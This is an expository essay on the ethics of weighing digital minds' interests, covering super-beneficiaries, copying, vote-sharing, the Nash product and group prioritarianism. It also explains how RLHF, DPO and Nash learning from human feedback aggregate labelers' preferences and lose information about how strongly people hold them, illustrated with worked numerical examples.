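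Philosophers disagree about whether an AI's preferences could deserve any weight. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues, without claiming conclusive proof, that artificial language agents, which use a language model to plan and act, have well-being. According to *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026), an artificial system with memories and projects may have successes and setbacks of its own, even if nobody knows whether it has experiences. That follows only if welfare depends on desires or agency, and some philosophers think welfare requires sentience.

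### Routes to a super-beneficiary

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) use "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, because they consider "utility monster" pejorative. Parfit thought such a being deeply impossible, but Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways in which digital minds might get more out of resources than people do. These minds might be easy to copy, need few resources to stay alive, or run very fast. They might feel pleasure more of the time, or more intensely. Their preferences might be easy to satisfy or unusually strong. They might have more of the things that some philosophers consider good in themselves, such as knowledge and friendship. The most efficient size for a mind might also be much larger or smaller than a human brain.

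Anyone with enough hardware can copy software exactly, so a digital population could grow as much in a few years as a human population does in centuries. The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* correctly objects that large numbers don't make any one mind more efficient, but needing fewer resources to live would. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy sustaining one person for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. The post replies that they offer little evidence that digital minds would need so few resources.

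Cheap digital minds would strain a welfare state. If everyone received the same basic income, rapid copying could push that income below what a human needs to survive. If the state instead spent money where it would extend life the most, it might fund another year of life for a digital mind rather than another day for a human. The post points out that states already pay disability benefits without treating other people unfairly, so they could pay humans more because humans need more. States would still need enough money to support everyone.

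Speed has a similar effect within a single mind. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think thousands, perhaps millions, of times faster than people. They argue that a mind that experiences a thousand years in one calendar year gets a thousand years' worth of well-being. At first, running twice as fast takes about twice as much hardware, so each extra processor adds nearly as much experience as the last. The benefit a person gets from extra resources diminishes much sooner.

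A maker could also build a mind that wants only for there to be at least fourteen stars, or for somebody to press a particular red button once. Some philosophers would ignore such preferences. But the maker could instead give the mind ordinary desires for love, knowledge and achievement, and satisfy them in virtual reality using few resources. A contented mind makes no further demands on others, but a planner who wants the highest total utility might spend resources on creating more contented minds instead of helping people who already exist.

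Unusually strong preferences are harder to make sense of, because choices between gambles show only how strong a preference is relative to the same individual's other preferences. A commenter on the forum post suggests starting with a digital copy of a human brain and changing it step by step, so that each change makes the same injury hurt more. This method can show that the last brain feels more pain than the first, but it might not show how much more, and it may give no answer if some changes increase pain while others reduce it.

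### Three objections to equal say

Equalising the range or variance of everyone's utilities would stop a party from dominating through strong preferences. Shulman and Bostrom raise three objections to such rules. First, the rules ignore how complex a mind is, so a digital thermostat may weigh as much as a person. Second, they ignore how a desire feels and the other signs people use to judge how much they want something. Third, they give a party with good alternatives no more weight than a party with none, so powerful parties may have no reason to accept them.

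A designer could answer the first two objections by giving more weight to complex minds and strong feelings. That would require a way to measure both, and a maker could build a mind to score high. The third could be answered by giving more weight to parties with more bargaining power. Super-beneficiaries would then get only what their bargaining power could secure, but Shulman and Bostrom worry that this comes close to "might makes right". This approach also gives no guidance to people who want to help the vulnerable regardless of how much power the vulnerable have.

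The Nash product faces one problem or the other, depending on the fallback. If the fallback is what happens when the parties don't cooperate, a digital mind that controls a city's electricity would have a strong bargaining position, while one that its owner could delete would have a very weak one. If the fallback is that nobody receives any service, this difference in power has no effect, but the third objection applies.

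### What a maker can exploit

Suppose Ada and a digital mind share 100 hours of computing time, and the fallback is that neither gets any. Ada values x hours at √x, so all 100 are worth 10 to her. The mind values every hour equally. This table shows how many hours Ada gets when the maker rescales the mind's utilities or copies it.

| What the maker builds | Ada's hours under the sum | Ada's hours under the product |
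|---|---|---|
| One mind, to which 100 hours are worth 10 | 25 | 33 |
| One mind, to which 100 hours are worth 30 | 3 | 33 |
| Nine copies of the first mind | 25 | 5 |
| Nine copies that share one party's weight | 100 | 33 |

If the system adds utilities, the maker gains by raising the scale of the mind's utilities, provided the system accepts the higher numbers. If the system multiplies them, raising the scale has no effect, but the shape of the mind's preferences matters. The mind gets two thirds of the time because its returns don't diminish and Ada's do. Earlier, a party could gain by falsely claiming constant returns, but here the claim is true. A mind that can use extra hardware to think faster might have nearly constant returns even if nobody planned to exploit the rule.

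A more extreme shape gives the mind no satisfaction from fewer than 99 hours and full satisfaction from 99. Any division that gives it fewer has a product of zero, so maximizing the product gives the mind 99 hours and Ada one. If the system can use a lottery, maximizing the product gives the mind a 56 percent chance of 99 hours, and otherwise Ada gets all 100. The mind can also get 99 hours when utilities are added. If its full satisfaction is worth 10, that division yields a total of 11, compared with 10 for giving Ada everything.

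A maker could even design how a mind feels about the fallback, which is what happens if cooperation breaks down. Maximizing the product gives more to a party with a better fallback, so a mind that didn't care whether cooperation broke down would have an advantage over people who depended on the service.

The simplest way to exploit the product is to increase the number of parties. If m copies and one human have the same utility function, the product is highest when all the shares are equal, so the human gets

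1 / (m + 1)

With 99 copies, Ada gets one hour. If the copies have constant returns and she still has diminishing returns, she gets 1/(2m + 1) of the time, where m is the number of copies. For 99 copies, that is about half an hour.

Copying a mind with constant returns doesn't change the division under the sum, because an hour adds the same amount whichever copy receives it. If the copies' returns diminish as Ada's do, copying increases their combined share under the sum too. With nine copies that each value x hours at √x, Ada gets 10 hours under either rule.

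### Copies that share one vote

Shulman and Bostrom ask what would happen if people could duplicate themselves. They expect constitutions would change to stop elections from going to whoever could afford the most clones. For example, people who made copies might have to share their vote with them. If such a restriction would be acceptable for humans, a similar one may be acceptable for digital minds.

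Under the Nash product, sharing a vote means giving each of m copies an exponent of 1/m. Ada then gets the same 33 hours however many copies there are, as the last row of the table shows. Making more copies no longer helps a digital mind, but it can still gain an advantage from the shape of its utility function.

Sharing one weight among the copies works less well with the sum when the parties are dividing something. If each copy's utility counts for a ninth, an hour always adds more to the sum if Ada gets it, so she gets all 100. Even if the copies have the same square-root utilities as she does, she gets 90 hours under the sum but 50 under the product. This problem doesn't arise when one decision applies to everyone, because nine copies with identical preferences then have exactly the influence of one.

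A shared vote also doesn't measure how much copies can suffer. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) holds that running a conscious program twice produces twice as much experience. Nine copies in pain would then suffer nine times as much as one. Giving them one vote about how to run a data centre may be fair, but it doesn't justify counting their pain only once.

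After ten years of different work, copies could also disagree about most things, yet each would still have only a ninth of a vote. The system could grant full votes after a waiting period or once the copies differed enough, but a maker could wait out the period or add superficial differences. Denying copies votes altogether may wrong them. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, an AI with a mind much like an ordinary adult's, and argues that giving her no say over the arrangements that affect her plausibly wrongs her. If a million copies had to share one vote, each would have almost as little say as Emma.

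It isn't clear how to count digital minds. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes an AI agent that starts seventeen instances of itself to work on a network, and asks whether this makes one agent or seventeen. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) adds that a language model's activity is spread over many conversations and data centres, and that any mind in it might not last through a whole conversation. Whether we count models, instances or conversations, a maker could produce more of them.

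### People who are going to split

The counting problem could arise before anyone makes a copy. In *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, Briggs and Nolan consider fission, in which one person splits into several. The philosopher David Lewis held that someone who will split into two is already two people, who share a single body until the split.

In their example, six people share a cherry pie. The first slice a person eats gives 32 units of enjoyment, and each further slice gives half as much as the one before. One diner then announces that they will split into a hundred people next week. On Lewis's view, 105 people are already at the table. An equal division gives each of them 32 units, for a total of 3,360. If the diner who will split eats the whole pie, a hundred people enjoy 63 units each, for a total of 6,300. Average enjoyment also rises, from 32 to 60.

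Counting 105 people also distorts the Nash product. If enjoyment rises smoothly within each slice, the product is highest when the diner who will split gets about four and a half slices and each of the others gets less than a third of one. Giving the hundred future people one shared weight would restore the equal division.

Briggs and Nolan also imagine a machine that splits a dying patient into two people. Both live as long as the patient would have, but in more pain, so each is only a little more than half as well off. Someone who wants the highest total well-being should use the machine repeatedly. If each split leaves people 60 percent as well off as before, ten rounds produce 1,024 people with about six times the original total, but each has less than 1 percent of the patient's well-being. An operator could face the same choice when deciding how many copies of a mind to run on limited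 hardware.

Someone who wants to maximize well-being could respond by counting moments of people's lives instead of people. The diner who is about to split then counts once while eating, because only one set of experiences exists at that time. But this seems to ignore the order of events in a life. Many people would rather have a miserable childhood and a happy old age than the reverse, even if the good and bad moments are otherwise the same. Briggs and Nolan suggest that this preference may be mistaken, or that the value of a moment may depend on the rest of the life. Another option is to reject Lewis's account of fission.

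### Fairness between groups

Vote sharing treats the copies of one mind as a single party. Group prioritarianism, a view from 2024, similarly treats all humans as one group and all digital minds as another. It responds to a problem with many familiar theories, which favour replacing a happy human with ten super-beneficiaries who each have a hundred times as much well-being, even though repeating this would eventually leave no humans. Giving extra weight to worse-off individuals doesn't prevent that outcome, because each replacement still adds value.

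The view adds up well-being within each group and then applies a function g, which rises more slowly as its input grows:

overall good = g(total human well-being) + g(total digital well-being)

Suppose digital minds are 1,000 times as efficient as humans at turning resources into well-being. If g is the square root, and humans get x percent of the resources and digital minds y percent, the best division maximises

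√x + √(1,000y)

This gives humans about 0.1 percent. If digital minds are 10,000 times as efficient, it gives humans about 0.01 percent.

With a logarithm, the efficiency of digital minds has no effect on the division:

ln x + ln(1,000y) = ln 1,000 + ln(x × y)

Each group then gets half, because this is a Nash product with the two groups as the parties and zero well-being as the fallback. Humanity's share stays at half no matter how many copies a maker produces.

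That protection depends on where the group boundaries lie. The view becomes ordinary prioritarianism if every individual is a separate group, and it can become total utilitarianism if everyone belongs to one group. One suggestion is to draw boundaries that help explain large differences in well-being, which would separate humans from super-beneficiaries but might also separate fast digital minds from slow ones. With four kinds of digital mind and a logarithmic rule, humanity's share falls to a fifth. The defence is that creating a new group takes more than creating a new individual, since society would have to treat the group's members differently, but a company that sold several distinct kinds of mind might meet that condition.

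The view can also neglect a large, badly-off group. If a handful of royals have wonderful lives and an astronomically large population has lives barely worth living, the larger group may have far more total well-being, so further gains to it count for less. If g flattens quickly enough, then on this view creating one more royal with a mediocre life is better than doubling the well-being of everyone in the larger group. The logarithm is less extreme, since doubling one group's total always counts for more than raising the other's by half. But a 10 percent gain for ten royals still counts as much as a 10 percent gain for a trillion poor people.

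One possible reply is to calculate a group's well-being differently, so that adding more and more poor lives raises it only slightly. Another is to accept the result, because humans are the small, well-off group compared with insects. This second reply may satisfy a defender of human survival, but it would do little for a large population of digital workers with bad lives.

### A tiny share that might satisfy both sides

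Shulman and Bostrom reach a similar division for different reasons. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99 percent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 percent to humans. Someone who wants the highest total well-being would find the split about 99.99 percent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They suggest that ordinary people might find the split at least 90 percent as good as humans having everything, because digital minds would make the economy astronomically richer.

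*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the 90 percent figure is unexplained. The figure presumably depends on extra wealth eventually doing little for people, but it is very sensitive to how quickly that happens. If human utility grows with the square root of resources, 0.01 percent of resources provides only 1 percent of the utility of having everything. If utility grows with the logarithm, the same share provides 90 percent only when total resources reach 10⁴⁰ times the amount at which utility is zero. If utility instead levels off, following 1 − 1/x, total resources of 100,000 times that amount are enough. The post notes that Bostrom thought in an earlier essay that the future might offer new ways for people to live better that require many resources, which would make the first two cases more plausible.

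The compromise can be attractive in advance even if it gives humans less than 90 percent of the value. If each side has an even chance of getting everything, each can expect half the value of its best outcome. Both then do better under the compromise as long as 0.01 percent gives humans more than half the value of having everything. Shulman and Bostrom add that the compromise hedges against either side being wrong about what matters and makes conflict less likely.

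Shulman and Bostrom think the compromise would be harder to maintain once digital minds outnumbered and outpaced humans. To protect it, they suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve it. In later work, they also consider minimum shares for humanity. One is a quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources for every person, which comes to 0.0008 percent for eight billion people, less than the compromise provides. Another would give existing humanity about 10 percent, though they think the case for it is weaker.

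### Many minds or a few monsters

In early 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. The median estimates were a 90 percent chance that such minds were possible in principle, a 20 percent chance that one would exist by 2030 and a 50 percent chance by 2050.

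Participants then assumed that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. Their median estimate was that digital minds would together have the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one, and of a trillion within ten. But they didn't expect much of this to come from super-beneficiaries, which the survey defined as minds with more than 1,000 times a human's welfare capacity. The median estimate of their share of digital welfare after ten years was 7.5 percent, and the most common answer was zero. Some participants saw little commercial reason to build a few enormous minds when many smaller ones would be cheaper and more useful.

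If they are right, designers should worry more about copying than about one mind with enormous stakes. But Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds likely or important. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) reports a separate survey by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, mainly about consciousness in infants. In that survey, 39 percent of respondents said that some future AI systems would be conscious, and 6 percent said that some current ones were. Respondents couldn't answer that they didn't know.

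*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller 2026) counts systems with visible traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn, which avoids the question of whether they are conscious. Its median projection, based on likely uses, is about 5 million such systems in 2030, 250 million in 2035 and 870 million in 2045. The uncertainty is large, and the upper end of the range for 2035 is 20 billion. At the median, most would be virtual friends, personal assistants and video game characters. Shiller expects demand to limit their numbers more than computing power does.

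These figures depend on what counts as one mind. Shiller counts a hundred minds if one model, running on one cluster of chips, talks to people as a hundred virtual friends. In an equal Nash division with one human, the human would get less than 1 percent if all hundred were parties, but half if the model were a single party. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* notes that Caviola and Saad considered telling participants how to separate one digital mind from another, but couldn't find a suitable criterion.

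### Whether installed preferences should count in full

Suppose a company builds 1,000 different assistants that sincerely want the city to subsidise its data centres. Because they aren't copies of one another, a rule that makes copies share a vote may not apply. If each has a full vote, the company has added 1,000 votes for its subsidy. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, societies must either change one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of such minds.

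An installed preference may still have value. People don't choose their genes or their upbringing, and their preferences matter anyway. Shulman and Bostrom propose that two beings with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status however they came into existence. They also point out that programmers, unlike parents, may have no natural default to leave alone, since they have to give a digital mind some preferences. But equal moral status doesn't require equal power. Bostrom and Shulman allow that the law could limit the political influence of illegally mass-produced copies so that nobody has a reason to make them.

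Another reason for caution is that satisfying an installed preference may not benefit the mind that has it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) makes this point about people whose wants are shaped by AI systems. It distinguishes satisfying an induced preference from the flourishing that comes with informed commitments that a person endorses on reflection and can revise. This distinction is hard to apply to a digital mind, because its maker could install the endorsement too. Whether the mind is free to revise the preference is better evidence, but its maker might also influence which arguments it finds convincing.

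Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent also doesn't reliably protect an AI whose maker has engineered it to agree. They advise against building a mind that will probably have a wretched life, even if it would be glad to exist, so its suffering counts whether or not it complains. They also recommend creating minds whose preferences don't strongly conflict with those of the existing population, especially if the minds are powerful.

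The debate about expensive tastes suggests who should bear the burden of the conflicts that remain. Cohen would compensate people for expensive tastes they can't help having. A digital mind can't help having the preferences its maker gave it, so on this view it could have a good claim to extra resources. But if everyone else had to meet that claim, the maker could obtain resources by creating needy minds. Shulman and Bostrom mention that if people could have a baby every few minutes, parents could be required to set aside enough money for each child's needs in advance. The same rule could apply to makers of digital minds. If a mind would need 60 hours of computing time to stay out of distress, its maker would have to supply those hours from the maker's own share.

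The mind's needs would then count in full, and its maker would gain nothing at other people's expense. But a maker might go bankrupt, underestimate the cost or build the mind in secret. Others would then have to give up some of their own hours or leave the mind in distress, although neither they nor the mind chose its preferences.

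## What preference training of language models does with intensity

Companies that train language models combine the preferences of many people. They infer these preferences mainly from people's choices between two answers.

### From comparisons to a reward

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the usual procedure for RLHF. From labelers' choices between pairs of answers, the developer fits a reward model, which gives every answer a score r. The fit assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a labeler picks answer y over answer z depends on the gap between their scores:

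P(y beats z) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(z) − r(y)))

The developer then tunes the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. A related method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), tunes the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

Each label records which answer a rater preferred, but not how strongly. The formula estimates strength from how often an answer wins, so a 95 percent win rate implies a larger gap than a 60 percent one. This estimate can be wrong because people can agree just as widely about minor flaws as about serious ones. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that nearly everyone would reject an answer with an obvious spelling mistake, and would also reject dangerous medical advice. The two corrections get similar scores, though the medical one matters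 far more. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method based only on comparisons can always find the model a developer would prefer, even if the developer's preferences are the only ones that count.

### Ranking by Borda score

When labelers disagree, one set of scores can't match everybody's preferences. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem that if the developer has unlimited comparisons and every answer can have its own score, the fitted reward model ranks answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen labeler prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

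The proof starts from the fact that the best-fitting scores reproduce each answer's average win rate:

Borda(y) = average over alternatives z of 1 / (1 + e^(r(z) − r(y)))

If the predicted rate for an answer were too low, raising its reward would improve the fit. The right-hand side rises with r(y), so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO ranks answers in the same order.

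An answer's Borda score is its average win rate against the other answers, so it depends on which other answers are included. Suppose 60 people prefer answer A to answer B and 40 prefer B to A, so A ranks first. The developer then adds answer C, a slightly worse copy of B. A beats both B and C 60 percent of the time, so its average is 60 percent. B beats A 40 percent of the time and C every time, so its average is 70 percent. B now ranks first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, raising a third answer's share of the sampled responses from 2 to 4 percent reverses the order of the other two.

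Real reward models also share parameters across answers, so the theorem describes them only approximately. Halpern and colleagues report that a model with this restriction can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every labeler agrees on which is better.

### Sixty mild preferences and forty strong ones

Suppose the 60 people value A at 10 and B at 9, while the other 40 value A at 2 and B at 10, all on a common scale where getting no answer is worth 0. This table shows which answer wins under each rule if everyone always picks the one they prefer. In the last column, the 40 people's utilities are a tenth as large.

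| Rule | Choice | Choice after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Reward fitted to comparisons | A | A |
| Sum | B (940 to 680) | A (608 to 580) |
| Product, fallback is no answer | B | B |
| Product, fallback is the answer each person likes less | 60% chance of A | 60% chance of A |

The reward model gives A a lead of ln(60/40), or about 0.4, and the lead would be the same if the 40 people barely preferred B. If the fallback is getting no answer, the product of everyone's gains reflects the 40 people's strong preference, because switching from A to B multiplies each of their gains by 5 and each of the other 60 people's gains by 0.9. If the fallback is the answer each person likes less, only the number of people who prefer each answer matters, as in the power cut example.

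Because labelers are inconsistent, their choices carry some information about the strength of their preferences. If each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula with these utilities, the 60 people pick A only 73 percent of the time, because they prefer it by just 1 unit. The other 40 almost always pick B, so B wins 56 percent of comparisons. But this effect soon reaches its limit, because a strong preference can at most make a labeler's choice certain. If the 60 people valued B at 8, they would pick A 88 percent of the time and A would win, although B would still have the higher sum by 880 to 680.

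This also means the Bradley–Terry model compares the strength of preferences across people. It treats two people as caring equally if they choose equally consistently, much as the rule based on just noticeable differences does. A careful labeler with a mild preference can therefore look like a careless one with a strong preference.

Ignoring the strength of preferences can favour an answer that few people care much about. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally large groups who want summaries of different lengths. The first group values long, medium and short summaries at 4, 1 and 0, the second at 0, 1 and 4, and the third at 0, 1 and 0. Medium beats each alternative by two groups to one, but its total is 3, while long and short each total 4. Among the three lengths, multiplying the values also favours medium, because long and short are each worth 0 to two of the groups, which makes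 their products 0.

Shirali and colleagues estimated the preferences of political groups from 5,101 people's answers to a survey question about buying an electric vehicle. Every group ranked the option with the highest Borda score second or third. A different option had the highest average reward.

### What a tied vote can hide

An even split among labelers between two answers can have several explanations. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices alone can't show which explanation is right. This table shows three extreme cases and two further questions that would distinguish them.

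| Population | Two different people disagree | One person changes their answer when asked again | People who abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's judgement wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two equal camps with firm preferences | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A developer could collect more labels in the first case, give the two camps different answers in the second, and choose either answer in the third. Saravanan and colleagues tested their methods only on synthetic data.

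The ambiguity matters especially when utilities are multiplied. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one answer is worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. Both answers have the same average utility, but multiplying the utilities of one person from each half gives 4 for the first answer and 3 for the second. If each person compares the two answers once, their choices split evenly and give no reason to prefer the first.

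For the sum, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much welfare the missing information can cost. They divide the best achievable average utility by the average a training method achieves, and call the worst case the method's distortion. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a parameter β measures how consistently people choose. With one comparison per person, every method has a distortion of at least

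(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

When β is 5, a person who finds one answer perfect and the other worthless picks the perfect one 99.3 percent of the time. The bound is then about 2.5, so for some populations any method achieves at most about 40 percent of the best possible average utility. The bound gets worse as labelers become more consistent, because their inconsistency reveals how strong their preferences are. For large β, the distortion of RLHF is at least about twice this bound. When training also penalizes drift from the original model, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in β. These are worst-case results and don't estimate how much current models lose.

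### Signals that carry intensity

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) finds that one comparison per person is enough to maximise the sum of utilities, which seems to contradict Gölz and colleagues. But the paper assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features and that everyone's weight vector has the same length. This normalisation fixes in advance how much each person counts, so the comparisons only have to show what people want on average.

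The product depends on how utilities are spread across the population, and one comparison per person still isn't enough to determine that. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, as long as the developer can vary the questions widely. One question about whether a person strongly prefers an answer is also enough, for almost any definition of "strongly". Many datasets already contain labels of this kind. According to *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the HelpSteer2-Preference project studied training methods that give strong preferences more weight.

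Response times may also indicate how strong a preference is. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) models a person as gathering evidence about two options until the evidence reaches a threshold, so a strong preference tends to produce a quick choice. The paper proves that choices and response times together reveal the population's average preference, even if each anonymous person answers only once. Knowing that average is enough to maximise the sum of people's utilities, but not the product.

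The method was tested on 98 people who chose between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. Its estimate of the average preference scored about 0.998 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for estimates from choices alone. The improvement is small, and comparing two long answers is a different task from comparing two payments. The method also assumes that everyone is equally cautious, so a hasty person would wrongly appear to care more. Standard datasets for training language models don't yet include response times, which the method needs.

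Whitfill and Slocum asked labelers how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, and collected more than 25,000 judgements. The labelers reported that this took about 6 to 10 percent longer than just choosing an answer. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56 percent less squared error than a model trained on choices. Training on the amounts also improved results on a benchmark of chatbot answers. But the payments were hypothetical, and Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeler's amounts by that person's standard deviation, so the data show which improvements matter most to each labeler but not which labeler cares most.

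### Training on the Nash product

Multiplying utilities requires a zero point for each person, though not knowledge of which labeler cares most. Comparisons don't provide a zero, because adding a constant to all of a person's scores changes none of their choices. Shirali and colleagues prove that, among rules that combine people's scores for an answer, only weighted sums can do without one. A developer could set the zero at a fallback answer, such as a polite refusal, that labelers can also compare with other answers.

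The first attempts to train on the product came from outside language modelling. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023; first circulated in 2022) describes a hypothetical delivery company whose AI neglects some locations. When engineers give deliveries there more weight, the AI starts to neglect other places. If the AI instead maximises the product of the locations' rewards, the engineers don't have to tune these weights, because the scale of each location's rewards makes no difference. For the same reason, entering larger numbers for a hospital's deliveries wouldn't give them priority.

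Fan and colleagues take the geometric mean of the users' rewards in each possible outcome, then average over outcomes, whereas Nash multiplied the users' expected gains. Suppose a coin toss gives everything to one of two users. Each has an expected gain of ½, so Nash's product is ¼. But one user always ends up with nothing, so Fan and colleagues score the toss at zero. They would rather give each user slightly less than half for certain. This guards against an AI that is fair only on average, but it also gives no value to tossing a coin for a single indivisible session.

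In general, even a close approximation to the policy that maximizes the product of users' rewards is provably intractable to compute. The algorithm therefore learns an approximate policy. It tracks what each user has received and chooses the action with the highest estimated product of users' total rewards, past and future. In two simulated environments, it achieved substantially higher products than methods based on weighted sums.

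Zhong and colleagues applied the product to RLHF in 2024. Their method records which party made each comparison and estimates a separate reward function for each party. It assumes that the parties' preferences depend on a few shared factors, so data from one party help to estimate the others' rewards. It then chooses the policy with the highest product under a pessimistic estimate of the rewards, to avoid favoring answers that look good only because data are scarce. They prove limits on how far the chosen policy can fall short of the best one. These guarantees require known parties and honest labels, and Kleine Buening and colleagues later showed that the method can reward parties for lying. Many datasets don't record who made each choice, so a developer couldn't apply the method to them.

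More recent work has used the product in training and clarified what data it needs. *TriAlign* (2026) trains a personalised language model to serve different social groups by maximising

(R₁ + ε) × (R₂ + ε) × … × (Rₘ + ε)

Here Rᵢ is the return for group i, and ε is a small positive number that keeps the calculation stable. Adding ε weakens scale invariance when returns are small. If ε is 0.1, raising a return from 0.1 to 0.2 increases its factor by 50 percent. Rescaling the same returns to 1 and 2 makes the increase 91 percent.

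Ge and colleagues show how to approximate the product from a few comparisons per person without estimating a separate reward function for each. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2024) proves that if people instead rank every option, the worst-case loss for the product need only grow with the logarithm of the number of options. For the sum, it grows with the square root of that number, even after normalisation. The product therefore loses less from missing information about intensity. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proposes using measures of welfare to decide whose feedback to collect, not which policy to choose.

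### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) uses Nash's idea of an equilibrium in a game, not his product of gains. In this game, two policies each produce an answer, and each policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer. NLHF trains the model towards an equilibrium. If one answer beats every other by majority, the equilibrium always gives that answer, apart from the effect of any penalty for drifting from the original model. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the equilibrium chooses among them at random.

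In the example with 60 mild and 40 strong preferences, NLHF would choose A if everyone answered consistently, while the Nash product would choose B if the fallback is giving no answer. NLHF doesn't measure how strong anyone's preference is, but Gölz and colleagues show that it achieves the lowest possible distortion for the sum of utilities, up to terms that matter less as β grows. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that in one summarisation experiment, a version of NLHF won 59.8 percent of comparisons with the same model trained by RLHF. But finding an equilibrium, as NLHF requires, is harder than maximising a score.

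*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to models that can give different groups different answers. Its algorithm needs only one comparison per user and gives each group on a list chosen in advance the same protection that NLHF gives the whole population. If an assistant could recognise the two camps in the example, it could give A to the 60 people and B to the 40, and everyone would get their favourite. This doesn't help when everyone must live with the same decision, as in the power cut.

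### What is known of deployed systems

According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), all the leading labs use RLHF. Halpern and colleagues write that many prominent deployments reduce disagreements to a majority vote before fitting the reward model. The vote replaces Borda scores with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat by majority. It also discards the win rates, so a 51 percent majority counts as much as a unanimous vote. In the earlier example with an extra copy of B, A would come first again.

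Public rankings of models can have a similar bias. Gölz and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by which answers users choose, in effect uses Borda scores. A model that many users slightly prefer can rank above one that is far better for a minority.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls some of the links between training methods and explicit rules for combining preferences "preprint-level rather than settled practice". No leading developer appears to have reported training a widely used assistant to maximise the Nash product of its users' gains. Some developers train models on written principles, an approach called Constitutional AI, but Halpern and colleagues point out that people must still agree on those principles and decide what to do when the principles conflict.
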